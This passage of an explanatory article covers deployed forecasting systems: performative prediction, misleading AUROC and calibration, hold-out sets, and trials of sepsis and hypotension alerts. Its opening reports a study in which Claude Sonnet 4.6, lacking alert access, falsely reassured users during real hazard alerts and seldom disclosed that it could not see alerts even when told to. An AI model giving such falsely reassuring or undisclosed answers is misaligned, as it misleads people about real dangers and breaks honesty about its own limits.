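He then built 117 test cases from records collected in October 2026. An official alert was active in 69 cases, and no alert was active in 32. The other 16 were for places outside the United States, which the alerts don't cover. He gave the cases to Claude Sonnet 4.6 with different prompts, with and without the alerts, and labelled the answers in the alert cases by hand. He counted an answer as false reassurance if it denied that there was an alert or a hazard.

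| Version | False reassurance during alerts | Any alarm with no alert | Alarm rated moderate or higher with no alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts visible, the assistant's full prompt | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Alerts visible, neutral prompt | 0% | 87.5% | 3.1% |
| No access to alerts, neutral prompt | 37.7% | 96.9% | 46.9% |
| No access, told to disclose this | 44.9% | 100% | 46.9% |

Without the alerts, the model often gave reassuring answers when there was a warning and raised alarms when there was no warning. Its falsely reassuring answers in the test described calm conditions or said there was no immediate threat, but none explicitly denied that an alert existed.

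When told to disclose that it couldn't see alerts, the model did so in only 12 of 69 answers. False reassurance rose from 37.7% to 44.9%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Giving the model the alerts removed false reassurance, but with the neutral prompt it still raised some alarm in 28 of the 32 cases without an alert (87.5%). All but one of those alarms were rated "minor", the lowest level. Adding one sentence that told the model to say plainly when there were no alerts and not to invent urgency cut the share to 31.3%.

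Fadurudeen built the assistant and labelled the answers alone. In his first round of labels, the full version had a false-reassurance rate of 9.1%, which fell to zero after he introduced more detailed categories. The alerts came from less than five days in one season, and none had the highest severity. Even so, labelling alone probably doesn't explain the gap between 26 cases and none with the same neutral prompt.

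A deployer can reduce the danger by making the software distinguish "no alert found" from "alerts not checked" and block reassuring answers in the second case. The deployer also needs a reliable way to find false reassurance in the assistant's answers. Fadurudeen first tried an automatic search for telltale phrases, which caught only 4 of the 57 cases he later found by hand.

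## When acting on a forecast changes the outcome

When the crew closes the flood barrier in time, the water at a gauge on the town side of the gates may never reach 4.0 m. Software that reads only this gauge will count every successful closure as a false alarm. In the season with 8 hits, 12 false alarms and 2 misses, it would record 20 false alarms and 2 floods, and a model retrained on that record would learn a base rate of 1% instead of 5%. The town can avoid this with a gauge on the river side, where the water rises whether or not the gates are shut.

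Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, borrow a distinction from the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Forecasting rain does not affect the rain, but forecasting a jump in the oil price can set off buying that changes the price. Intensive care is like the oil market because doctors use forecasts to change the outcome. Once a doctor has treated a patient, nobody can observe what would have happened without the treatment.

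### Retraining on treated patients

Suppose a hospital treats every patient whose forecast risk of collapse is above 30%. The model flags 1,000 such patients a year, 40% of whom would collapse without treatment, and treatment halves that risk. With treatment, 200 patients collapse. Of the 800 who don't, treatment saved 200 and the other 600 would have been fine anyway, but the hospital can't tell from its records which patients it saved. Only 20% of the alerts now precede a collapse, so the model seems to overstate the risk by a factor of two.

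The hospital then retrains the model on the year's records. The new model forecasts a 20% risk for the same kind of patient, which is below the threshold, so the hospital stops treating them. The next year 400 patients collapse, although neither the patients nor the treatment has changed. Retraining on that year's records brings the forecast back to 40%, and treatment resumes. The hospital would alternate between 200 and 400 collapses a year. Pooling the records from one treated and one untreated year doesn't help, because the average risk is exactly 30%, which is not above the threshold.

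Balcarcel and colleagues describe the same problem with a model that forecasts low blood pressure in sepsis patients. Staff respond to a forecast with fluids and hydrocortisone, the patient's blood pressure does not drop, and the forecast appears to have been wrong. The models that prompt the most effective treatment can therefore look the least accurate, and clinicians may stop using them.

Automatic monitoring can lead to the same mistake. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) presents PITMonitor, a tool that raises an alarm when a deployed model's calibration shifts. The alarm does not show whether calibration has improved or worsened, so the user has to inspect a histogram. Even then, the user cannot tell whether the model overstates risk or a treatment is working, because both lead to fewer events than forecast.

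### Self-defeating and self-fulfilling forecasts

Acting on a forecast can make it wrong (a self-defeating forecast) or right (a self-fulfilling one). Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, give a hospital example of each. A forecast that a patient will soon be readmitted can prompt follow-up care that prevents the readmission. A forecast that a patient will die can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies.

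*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) points out that sometimes no correct forecast exists. This is true of the 1,000 flagged patients if the hospital treats them only when the model forecasts a risk above 30%. Their risk is 20% with treatment and 40% without it, so any forecast above 30% is too high and any other forecast is too low.

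Self-fulfilling forecasts are harder to correct. Balcarcel and colleagues give a hypothetical example involving ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A hospital offers it only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. Its model predicts a 9% chance for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant, so they don't get ECMO, and they die. After retraining on these deaths, the model predicts a 0% chance for such patients. The other hospital could at least learn the true risk from the collapses after it stopped treatment. This hospital can never learn from its records whether ECMO would have worked for these patients, even if the technology improves, because none of them receive it.

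*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced. This could slow the spiral, but if the hospital excludes all of those outcomes, only old records remain. Cases where doctors treated patients despite a forecast of a poor outcome would be more informative. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* adds that a forecast can be self-fulfilling without changing the outcome. If doctors withdraw treatment from a patient who would have died anyway, the forecast did no harm, but it still prevented them from learning whether it was right.

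### Performative prediction

In performative prediction, using a model changes the data on which it is judged. Perdomo and colleagues introduced the term to machine learning in 2020. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, trace the word to the philosophy of language, where "I promise" is performative because saying it makes the promise. The effect can be deliberate. Some American school districts, for example, forecast which pupils are unlikely to graduate in order to help them graduate.

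Kehrenberg and colleagues distinguish two goals for a model in this setting. A performatively stable model is the best fit to the data its own use produces, so retraining on that data leaves it unchanged. A performatively optimal model has the lowest error when each model is judged on the data its own use produces.

Neither goal is the same as helping patients. Suppose the hospital now adjusts the intensity of treatment to the forecast, so that a forecast of *p* leads to a true risk of 0.4 − 0.5*p*. A forecast of 40% leads to a risk of 20%, so the retrained model forecasts 20%. With further retraining, the forecasts are 30%, 25% and 27.5%, and they eventually settle at 26.7%, where the forecast matches the true risk.

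| Forecast | Collapses per 1,000 patients | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 40% (the untreated risk) | 200 | 0.200 |
| 32.5% (performatively optimal) | 238 | 0.189 |
| 26.7% (performatively stable) | 267 | 0.196 |

Of the three forecasts, the one that leads to the fewest collapses has the worst Brier score. Repeated retraining ends at the forecast that leads to the most collapses, and from then on the model appears perfectly calibrated.

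### When a rising AUROC means harm

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, worked out when this kind of harm escapes the usual checks. In their main example, a medical centre wants to give less radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer, because of its side effects. It decides to keep the treatment for those likely to live longest. Researchers train a model on past patients, all of whom had radiotherapy, to forecast six-month survival from the growth rate of the tumour.

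Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the centre stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. The centre has withdrawn the treatment from the patients it helped and kept it for those it didn't help. Invented figures show what happens to the AUROC:

| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors among 100 patients with slow-growing tumours | 60 | 60 |
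| Survivors among 100 patients with fast-growing tumours | 40 | 20 |
| AUROC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Twenty more patients die within six months, and the model ranks patients better than before.

Under the paper's definitions, a model is harmful to a group if the group's expected outcome is worse under the new treatment policy than under the old one, and self-fulfilling if its AUROC stays the same or rises after deployment. This differs from the usual meaning of "self-fulfilling" because AUROC measures only how well the model ranks patients. The model forecast 40% survival for fast-growing tumours, but actual survival is now 20%, so the forecast probability has become less accurate.

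The formal result assumes that the model uses one feature with two values, such as fast or slow growth. Before deployment, doctors treated either everyone or no one. Afterwards they treat only one of the two groups, and the mix of patients stays the same. Treatment therefore changes for exactly one group, and the AUROC rises if the gap between the groups widens. Whether that is good depends on which group changed:

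| Who gets treatment now | Policy before the model | AUROC rises | AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the better prognosis | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with the better prognosis | Treat no one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at higher risk | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at higher risk | Treat no one | Harm | Benefit |

The radiotherapy example belongs in the first row. The 1,000 flagged patients belong in the last row if nobody treated such patients before. If the data also include 1,000 low-risk patients with a 10% chance of collapse, treating the flagged group prevents 200 collapses but lowers the AUROC from 0.70 to 0.60. A manager who withdrew the model because its AUROC fell would bring those collapses back.

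These conditions do not depend on the model's AUROC before deployment, so even excellent results on past data cannot rule out harm. In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful self-fulfilling models without assuming extreme treatment effects, and in some cases the AUROC rose by more than 0.1.

### Calibrated before and after

Calibration gives a different result. Let *r*₁ be a group's risk with treatment and *r*₀ its risk without. The change in the group's risk after deployment is

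change in risk = (share treated after − share treated before) × (*r*₁ − *r*₀)

If the model is calibrated both before and after deployment, each group's risk equals the same forecast both times, so that risk has not changed. Then either the group's treatment did not change or the treatment has no effect on the outcome. Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that such a model is not useful for treatment decisions.

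Much of this holds for models with many features. A calibrated model's average forecast equals the share of patients who have the event. If the mix of patients stays the same, the average forecast does too, so the total number of events cannot have changed. Some patients could still have benefited while others with the same forecast were harmed to an equal extent.

"Not useful" is too strong, however. If the medical centre had withdrawn radiotherapy only from patients with slow-growing tumours, survival would have stayed the same and the model would have remained calibrated, but those patients would have been spared the side effects. The theorem shows that the outcome being forecast has not changed, but a model can be valuable for other reasons.

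### Testing the assumptions

The assumption of a uniform past policy is the least realistic, because doctors usually treat some patients in every group before a model arrives. Suppose they treated half of a high-risk group and half of a low-risk group, each with 1,000 patients, and now treat only the high-risk group. Both groups change, and a falling AUROC can accompany either benefit or harm:

| Treatment effect | Events before | Events after | AUROC |
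|---|---|---|---|
| Halves the risk in both groups (40% to 20%, 10% to 5%) | 375 | 300 | Falls from 0.68 to 0.60 |
| Barely helps the high-risk group (40% to 38%, 10% to 5%) | 465 | 480 | Falls from 0.72 to 0.69 |

The table of harm and benefit therefore can't be applied to most real deployments. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend it only for judging afterwards whether a model deployed without proper evaluation may have done harm, not for evaluating new models. They leave continuous features and mixed past policies to later work. Even so, the two rows above show that the AUROC does not measure whether patients are better off.

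They also suggest that successful treatment, which can lower an AUROC, might have done so in the 2021 test of Epic's sepsis model. That explanation cannot apply to silent tests, where clinicians never see the scores.

*2-Step Agent* (Nyberg, Tugnoli and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to the person who reads the forecast. The paper, which shares an author (Giovanni Cinà) with the earlier one, simulates a perfectly rational doctor choosing between two doses of chemotherapy. The doctor does not know exactly how well the treatment works and learns from the model's forecast. When the doctor was wrong only about the treatment's effect, the forecast corrected the error and outcomes improved. But when the doctor was wrong about the doses past patients had received, outcomes could be worse than with no forecast.

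The right response to a forecast of two months to live depends on how the patients in the training data were treated. A heavy dose might help if they received minimal treatment, but palliative care is probably kinder if they already received the heaviest treatment. Better calibration cannot solve this, because the forecast describes outcomes under the old treatment policy. A developer can help by telling users how those patients were treated. The simulations covered only simple linear relationships and one forecast per doctor, so they show that the harm is possible but not how common it is.

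### Forecasting the outcome of each action

A hospital can avoid much of the problem by forecasting risk both with and without treatment. For the flagged patients, the risk is 20% with treatment and 40% without it. Both figures stay correct whether or not the hospital treats the patients, and retraining gives the same figures as long as the records include both treated and untreated patients.

A conditional forecast, as Boeken and colleagues call it, predicts the outcome for each possible action. In their Covid-19 example, a forecast of many cases can lead a government to impose social distancing, which keeps cases low and makes the forecast wrong. A conditional forecast of many cases without distancing and few with it remains correct whether or not the government acts. The difference between the two predictions also shows how much distancing reduces cases, which is an input to the cost-loss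 rule.

A conditional forecast works only if it affects the outcome through the recorded action alone. This condition fails if nurses check flagged patients more often and nobody records the extra checks. It also fails when many people act on the same forecast but the records cover only one person's choice. Kehrenberg and colleagues give the example of a navigation app that sends everyone leaving a concert down the same quick side road. The forecast must then depend on how many drivers take the road.

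A second condition is that nothing unrecorded may influence both the action and the outcome. Doctors break it whenever they treat the patients who look most ill. Suppose half of the 1,000 flagged patients look worse and have an untreated risk of 60%, while the other half have a risk of 20%. Treatment halves the risk for everyone, but doctors treat 80% of the first group and 20% of the second:

| Patients | Collapses among the treated | Collapses among the untreated |
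|---|---|---|
| Looked worse | 120 of 400 (30%) | 60 of 100 (60%) |
| Looked better | 10 of 100 (10%) | 80 of 400 (20%) |
| All | 130 of 500 (26%) | 140 of 500 (28%) |

A model whose only input is whether each patient received treatment would estimate from the last row that treatment has almost no effect. If staff also recorded how each patient looked, the model could compare treated and untreated patients who looked similar and estimate that treatment halves the risk. The data would still need to include some treated and some untreated patients of each kind.

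Recording the action is therefore necessary but may not be enough. *Bridging Predictions and Interventions* (2026) explains that people observe only the outcome of the decision they made and must estimate what would have happened under the alternatives. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend using data from randomised trials for models that make these estimates. Without a trial, developers have to assume that the records include every important factor that influenced both treatment and outcome, an assumption they cannot verify from the records alone.

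Some forecasts may be easier to make than others. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes ranking liver patients partly by how long they would survive without a transplant. A hospital that does this doesn't need to forecast how long they would survive with one, but it ranks patients by urgency, which may differ from how much a transplant would help them.

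### Forecasts for the action nobody took

If a hospital treats a patient, it can check the forecast for treatment but not the forecast for no treatment. Boeken and colleagues show that scoring only the forecast that can be checked can reward bad forecasts. In a medical version of their example, one treatment gives a 50% chance of recovery and another gives 25%, and the hospital chooses the treatment with the higher forecast chance. If the forecast supplier honestly reports both figures, the hospital chooses the first treatment, and the expected Brier score is 0.25.

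A dishonest supplier reports 20% for the first treatment and 25% for the second. The hospital chooses the second treatment, which is worse. The 25% forecast is correct, so the supplier's expected Brier score improves to 0.19. The false 20% forecast is never tested because the hospital doesn't use the first treatment. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules cannot prevent this in general.

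One of their solutions is to reward the supplier mainly for how well patients do, with a smaller bonus for accuracy. The bonus must be too small to make a worse treatment profitable. Another is to score only the gap between the forecast and the observed frequency, so that the supplier gains nothing from choosing outcomes that are easier to predict. For one action with *n* patients, forecast *f* and observed frequency *o*, the estimate is

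(*o* − *f*)² − *o*(1 − *o*)/(*n* − 1)

The last term removes the gap that chance alone would produce. If the forecast is 20% and 24 of 100 treated patients collapse, the result is about −0.0002, so there is no sign of an error. The method still cannot test a forecast for an action that nobody takes.

### Keeping an untreated comparison

The hospital can get the missing data from a hold-out set, a random group of patients whose risk scores it withholds from their doctors. The developer retrains the model only on these patients' records, so it continues to forecast the risk under ordinary care, when doctors have no score to act on. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) notes that this gives an unbiased update, but the patients in the hold-out set lose any benefit from the score. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical considerations of use of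 hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, stress that these patients can still have any treatment their doctors think they need.

The number of patients to hold out is a trade-off, which is the subject of *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (2022). In the example of the flagged patients, too small a set could by chance give an estimate of 30% or less, and the hospital would wrongly stop treating everyone the next year. The table assumes the worst case, in which no held-out patient gets treatment:

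| Patients held out | Extra collapses among them | Chance of wrongly stopping treatment | Expected extra collapses, including the next year's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5 | 15% | 35 |
| 50 | 10 | 10% | 28 |
| 100 | 20 | 2.5% | 24 |
| 200 | 40 | 0.2% | 40 |

Of these sizes, 100 is the best, but 20 patients would still suffer a collapse that treatment would have prevented. Whether that is acceptable is an ethical question. Chislett and colleagues argue that hold-out sets are generally necessary for updating such models, because in most British health care it is impractical to record every action taken in response to a score. But they accept that a hold-out set may be unjustifiable, even with volunteers, when going without a score could seriously harm a patient.

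On statistical grounds, they prefer to select individual patients at random, usually without asking for consent, because volunteers are unlikely to be typical. Selecting whole hospitals at random gives patients at the same hospital equal care, but makes care depend on where people live. If no hold-out set is acceptable, the hospital can keep its records from before it used the model and compare patients just above and just below the treatment threshold. These two groups have almost equal risks, so a clear difference in outcomes probably comes from the treatment, although the result applies only near the threshold.

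### Monitoring after deployment

The deployer should start logging on the first day, because nobody can reconstruct the data later. For every forecast, the log should contain the model version, the inputs, the recommendation, whether anyone saw it, what they did and when, and the outcome. Staff should also record why they depart from the advice, since their reasons often include information the model lacks. To save staff time, the software should collect as much of the log as possible from existing records of orders and treatments.

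Retraining should use the recorded action as an input or rely on the hold-out set. Before switching models, the deployer should list the cases where the new model's advice differs from the old one's. If a group of patients is about to lose a treatment because the group's risk has fallen, someone should check whether the treatment caused the fall.

After every update, the old evidence of benefit may also no longer apply, and hospitals can rarely run a new trial. Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness*, use data from an earlier trial to calculate the best and worst average outcomes that an updated model could plausibly produce. They assume that a correct prediction never leads to a worse outcome than a wrong one. They also assume that users rely more on a model that performs better for the type of patient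 in question, and that this added reliance helps when the prediction is right and does harm when it is wrong.

Trial data can disprove these assumptions but not confirm them. Zhang and colleagues tested the method only in a simulation based partly on real data. The method also requires that the prediction does not change the true answer. This holds for a model that detects pneumonia on an X-ray, but not for one that forecasts a collapse that doctors then prevent.

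Accuracy alone is a poor measure to monitor. Van Amsterdam and colleagues write that guidance from the US and European medicines regulators focuses mainly on predictive performance, and call for more attention to patients' outcomes and changes in treatment. Balcarcel and colleagues would also measure how often clinicians follow the model's advice. If clinicians follow it closely and the model's accuracy falls, the treatment may be working. Comparing outcomes before and after deployment can help, but other changes at the hospital may also affect outcomes, so a comparison group from the same period is better.

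The software can calculate scores for the held-out patients without showing them to anyone. For patients with a forecast risk of 40%, the deployer can then compare two event rates:

| Event rate when staff see the score | Event rate in the hold-out set | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | The forecast is right, and acting on it helps |
| 20% | 20% | The model overstates the risk, and showing the score changes nothing |
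| 40% | 40% | The forecast is right, but staff don't act on it or their actions don't work |
| 40% | 20% | The model overstates the risk, and acting on it does harm |

A monitor that checked calibration only among patients whose scores staff had seen would raise an alarm in the first case, where the system works, but not in the last, where the system harms patients.

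## Testing whether acting on forecasts helps

A hold-out set is a small randomised trial, because chance decides whose doctors see the score. *Integrating artificial intelligence into healthcare systems* notes that few medical AI systems have reached a randomised trial and fewer still have shown a meaningful benefit in one. Deployers more often rely on accuracy, but an accurate forecast may change few outcomes. Suppose 1,000 patients would collapse under ordinary care, and a model flags 800 of them in time. Doctors are already treating 600 of the 800. Staff respond to half of the other 200 alerts, and treatment prevents collapse in 30% of those 100 patients. The system flags 80% of the patients who would collapse but prevents only 30 of the 1,000 collapses, or 3%.

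### Four tests, from cheapest to most convincing

| Test | What the deployer does | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay on past data | Runs the system on old records | Accuracy, and savings where the effect of the action is known | How staff respond, and what the response does to patients |
| Silent running | Runs it on live data and hides the output | Whether data arrive in time, and how many alerts staff would get | The same |
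| Staged introduction | Switches it on at some sites before others | Whether care and outcomes change | Whether something else caused the change |
| Randomised trial | Lets chance decide who gets the output | The average effect at the sites tested | Why it worked, and whether it would work elsewhere |

Replay is more informative for a town than for a hospital. Closing the gates doesn't change how much water comes down the river, so the town can run the system on old seasons and add up what each closure would have cost and saved. A hospital's records don't show how patients would have responded to treatments they weren't given. For this reason, Taj, Osman and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, excluded both replay and silent running from their systematic review. They included only studies that had a comparison group or period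 and in which clinicians saw the output in time to act on it. Their searches, which ran to May 2026, returned 438 distinct records, but only nine studies qualified, the latest from 2025.

Comparing outcomes before and after the system starts is the easiest live test, but it can mislead badly because a town is most likely to buy a forecasting system after a terrible season. Suppose a town had 16 floods last year and lost 1,600,000. An average season has 10 floods, so next year's losses will probably be about 600,000 lower even if the crew ignores every alert.

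Introducing the system in stages lets evaluators compare sites that have started using it with sites still waiting, which go through the same weather or winter flu. In a stepped-wedge trial, every site begins without the system, and the sites switch to it in random order until all of them have it. This suits managers who want the system everywhere. However, the data collected with the system come mostly from later months than the data collected without it, so the result depends on how well the analysis corrects for changes over time.

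Randomising individual patients avoids that problem, but a doctor who learns from the alerts on one patient may treat the next one differently, even if that patient is in the comparison group. Researchers therefore often randomise whole wards or shifts. This requires more patients, because patients on the same ward tend to have similar outcomes and so each adds less information. With *m* patients per ward and a correlation *ρ* between their outcomes, the trial needs 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ* times as many patients as one that randomises individually. For 50 patients per ward and a correlation of 0.02, this factor is 1.98, so 2,000 patients provide about as much information as 1,010 randomised individually.

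Researchers can also run a model silently within a randomised trial. In a test of Epic's sepsis model, they silenced the alerts for the comparison group but recorded when each would have gone out, according to ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics*. This lets researchers compare flagged patients in both groups, so the thousands who never triggered an alert don't dilute the effect.

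A cautious deployer could also randomise only borderline cases. When the flood probability is exactly at the barrier's 10% threshold, the town loses nothing on average by deciding at random whether to use the barrier. A hospital could do the same with patients right at its treatment threshold.

### Less low blood pressure, but no clear gain for the kidneys

The Hypotension Prediction Index, which warns anaesthetists that a patient's blood pressure is about to drop, has done well in trials that measured blood pressure. *Effectiveness of the hypotension prediction index in non-cardiac surgeries* (Felippe, Pinho and colleagues, 2025) pooled 11 randomised trials with 789 patients. When anaesthetists used the index, patients spent 16 fewer minutes with a mean pressure below 65 mmHg, though results varied widely between trials. Averaged over the whole operation, the shortfall below 65 mmHg shrank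 by only 0.23 mmHg.

Low blood pressure matters to patients mainly because doctors think it damages organs, especially the kidneys. In *Hemodynamic Management Guided by the Hypotension Prediction Index in Abdominal Surgery*, Ripollés-Melchor, Tomé-Roca and colleagues (2025) tested whether acting on the index reduces this damage, at 27 hospitals in Spain and one in Jordan. They randomised older or sicker patients having major abdominal surgery and analysed 917 of them. In one group, a protocol called for fluids or drugs whenever the index passed 80. In the other, anaesthetists followed their usual practice, which for 46% of patients included a different kind of advanced monitor.

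Moderate or severe kidney injury occurred in 28 of 459 patients with the index (6.1%) and 32 of 458 without it (7.0%). The adjusted risk ratio, the risk with the index divided by the risk without it, was 0.89 (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 1.49). At a baseline rate of 7.0%, that interval ranges from 32 fewer injuries per 1,000 patients to 34 more. Either difference would matter to a hospital, so the trial does not rule out a worthwhile benefit or serious harm. Overall complications and deaths were also similar in the two groups.

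The trial was too small to answer the question reliably. Ripollés-Melchor and colleagues had planned it to detect a fall in the rate from 10% to 5%, but the comparison group's rate was only 7%. Even if the index had halved that rate, a trial of this size would have had only about a two-in-three chance of finding a significant difference.

A much smaller effect is more plausible, because low pressure is only one cause of kidney injury. If it causes a fifth of these injuries and the index prevents half of the low pressure, injuries would fall by a tenth, from 7.0% to 6.3%. A trial would need roughly 40,000 patients to detect that reliably. These shares are invented, but they show how a system could largely prevent the event it forecasts and hardly reduce the harm. Similarly, the barrier crew could keep the river out every time and the low road would still flood if most of its water came up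 through the drains.

Low blood pressure may also be a sign of an underlying problem rather than the cause of harm. A patient who is bleeding has low pressure and is at risk of kidney injury, and a drug that raises the pressure doesn't stop the bleeding. The drugs may also have harmful effects, which could offset some of the benefit. In the Spanish and Jordanian trial, 89% of patients in the index group received drugs to support their circulation, compared with 77% in the other group.

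Ripollés-Melchor and colleagues did not measure low blood pressure during the operations or record how closely anaesthetists followed the protocol, so we can't tell whether the index failed to reduce low pressure or whether reducing it failed to help. Habicher and colleagues did measure low pressure in a lung surgery trial, which Yao, Asseff and colleagues (2026) describe in *Year in Review 2025*. Patients in the index group had fewer and shorter episodes, but 5 of 75 had kidney injury, compared with 3 of 71 under standard care. We can learn little about the effect on kidney injury from eight cases.

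BigpAK-2, another trial in the same review, had better results with a broader response. It selected 1,180 surgical patients using risk factors and urine markers of kidney stress. Its care bundle included closer monitoring, better fluid management and avoiding drugs that harm the kidneys. Within three days, 14.4% of patients who received the bundle had moderate or severe kidney injury, compared with 22.3% of those who did not. But by day 90, serious kidney problems were about equally common, at 11.0% with the bundle and 10.6% without it.

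### Sepsis alerts and who responds to them

For sepsis, the treatment is less in doubt, since antibiotics help and delay is dangerous. Al-Juhani and colleagues still describe the evidence for better patient outcomes as inconsistent in *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (2025). The table combines results from their review, from Taj and colleagues, and from the trial *Effect of Automated Real-Time Feedback on Early-Sepsis Care*:

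| System | Comparison | Care | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREWS, five US hospitals | Alerts confirmed within three hours or not | Antibiotics about 1.8 hours sooner | Deaths 3.3 percentage points lower |
| COMPOSER, two US emergency departments | After introduction against a modelled forecast | Full treatment bundle for 53.4% against 48.4% | Deaths 9.5% against 11.4% |
| Machine-learning alert, Thailand | Randomised shifts | Antibiotics within an hour for 68.4% against 60.1% | Too few patients to judge deaths |
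| Epic's model with a message to a pharmacist, one US hospital | Randomised patients | Antibiotics after 2.3 hours against 3.0 | 24.1 days alive and out of hospital against 22.5 |
| Paging alerts about late treatment | Randomised patients | Full treatment bundle for 22.7% against 17.1% | Deaths 8.4% against 8.3% |

The TREWS figure is the easiest to misread because the study compared prompt responses to alerts with late or missing ones, not hospitals with and without TREWS. The system, developed at Johns Hopkins, monitored 590,736 patients, and the researchers analysed 6,877 with sepsis whom it had flagged before they received antibiotics. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* notes that an overwhelmed team may leave alerts waiting and also provide worse care, which could skew the comparison.

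Here is how that could produce the whole result. Suppose confirming an alert has no effect on survival:

| Ward | Flagged patients | Confirmed within three hours | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well staffed | 600 | 480 | 12% |
| Short-staffed | 400 | 160 | 20% |

Among patients with a prompt confirmation, 14.0% die, compared with 17.3% of the rest. Staffing accounts for all of this 3.3-point difference, which is the same size as the one in the study. The real bias is probably smaller, because the TREWS researchers adjusted for many factors. It could even run the other way, because staff may respond fastest to the patients who look most ill. Taj and colleagues reasonably rated the risk of bias as serious.

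*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) covered 6,217 sepsis patients at two San Diego emergency departments during the 705 days before alerts from the COMPOSER model began and the 145 days after. The death rate fell from 10.3% to 9.5%, a change that chance could easily explain. But the researchers' time-series model predicted that the rate would have risen to 11.4% without COMPOSER, and they report the gap between 11.4% and 9.5% as the benefit. More than half of the estimated benefit therefore depends on the predicted rise from 10.3% to 11.4%. Such a rise is plausible, since the alerts ran from December to April and the time-series model allowed for the season, but the study had no comparison group without alerts to confirm it.

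An alert can also change who counts as a sepsis patient. The two departments had about 1,150 cases in the 145 days, roughly 110 more than at the earlier rate. If the alerts led doctors to diagnose 90 mild cases they would otherwise have missed, and all 90 patients survived, removing those cases would return the death rate to 10.3%. This is only a possibility, because winter could equally explain the extra cases and the median severity score did not change. A trial can avoid the problem by counting deaths among everyone who arrives, whatever their diagnosis.

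Deaths fell significantly at only one of the two sites. Boussina and colleagues suggest that the alert reduced deaths by leading to earlier antibiotics, because patients got them sooner when the nurse answered the alert with "Will Notify MD Immediately". This comparison has the same weakness as the TREWS one, because nurses would call a doctor soonest for the patients who most obviously needed one. Boussina and colleagues did not study patients without sepsis, some of whom may have received antibiotics they didn't need.

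### What happened when chance decided

The Thai trial, Kijpaisalratana and Saoraya's *Real-time machine learning-assisted sepsis alert enhances the timeliness of antibiotic administration*, randomised shifts in an emergency department. Taj and colleagues say the comparison shifts used a conventional rule-based alert, which would make this a test of the model rather than of alerts in general, but Al-Juhani and colleagues describe the comparison as standard care. With the machine-learning alert, more patients got antibiotics within an hour, but the median time fell only from 50 minutes to 46. It is uncertain whether a four-minute difference would save lives, and the trial, with 574 patients, was far too small to test this.

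Alerts can improve care without detectably changing the death rate. In the paging trial, 5.6% more patients received the full treatment bundle. If the bundle prevents a quarter of deaths and 8.3% of patients die, the alerts would lower the death rate by about 0.12 percentage points, and a trial would need well over a million patients to detect that. The similar death rates in the two groups are therefore no evidence that the alerts were useless. The same is true of the results in *Clinical Decision Support for Septic Shock in the Emergency Department*, a trial in children's emergency care. It found that prediction alerts changed neither the timing of antibiotics nor the odds of shock, but the interval for the odds of shock ran from about half to more than double.

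In the trial of Epic's model, patients in the alert group got antibiotics 0.7 hours sooner and spent more days alive and out of hospital. This is surprising because the trial took place in 2019 and so used version 1, which Kamran and colleagues found no better than chance before doctors had begun treatment. The model may have worked better in the trial because the hospital and patients were different. But the alerts also went to a pharmacist, who could speed up the antibiotics whether or not the doctor already suspected sepsis. The trial tested the model and the pharmacist together, so it cannot show how much each contributed.

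Saudi researchers ran a much larger trial, SCREEN, of an alert that didn't use machine learning. The alert went out when a patient showed two of three signs within 12 hours: fast breathing, low blood pressure or a changed mental state. The trial ran on 45 wards at five hospitals from October 2019 to July 2021, using a stepped-wedge design in which each ward switched from silent to visible alerts at a randomly assigned time. Critical Care Reviews reports that 3.2% of 29,442 patients on wards with visible alerts died in hospital within 90 days, compared with 3.1% of 30,613 on wards with silent alerts. After adjustment, however, the risk of death was 15% lower with visible alerts (95% interval 7% to 23%).

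This can happen because the pandemic arrived in the middle of the trial. Suppose the death rate without alerts was 2.5% in the early months and 4.0% in the later ones, and the alerts cut either rate by 15%. If 60% of the patients without alerts came early, their overall death rate would be 3.1%. If only 15% of the patients with alerts came early, theirs would be 3.2%. The crude rates would show no benefit even though the alerts reduced deaths. In the trial, 11.8% of patients with visible alerts had Covid-19 on admission, compared with 5.2% of the others, so some adjustment was clearly necessary, but the estimated benefit depends entirely on whether that adjustment was right.

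SCREEN also found possible harms. Among patients with visible alerts, 4.5% started dialysis or similar treatment, compared with 3.6% of those without. Infections with *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut bacterium that often follows antibiotic use, affected 0.6% of patients with visible alerts and 0.5% of those without. Emergency resuscitation calls were also more common with visible alerts. All three differences remained significant after adjustment. HealthManagement's *electronic sepsis screening and mortality* mentions changes in antibiotic use as a possible cause of the increases in dialysis and infections, and better communication between nurses and doctors as a possible reason for the lower death rate.

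### Kidney alerts and nurses' worries

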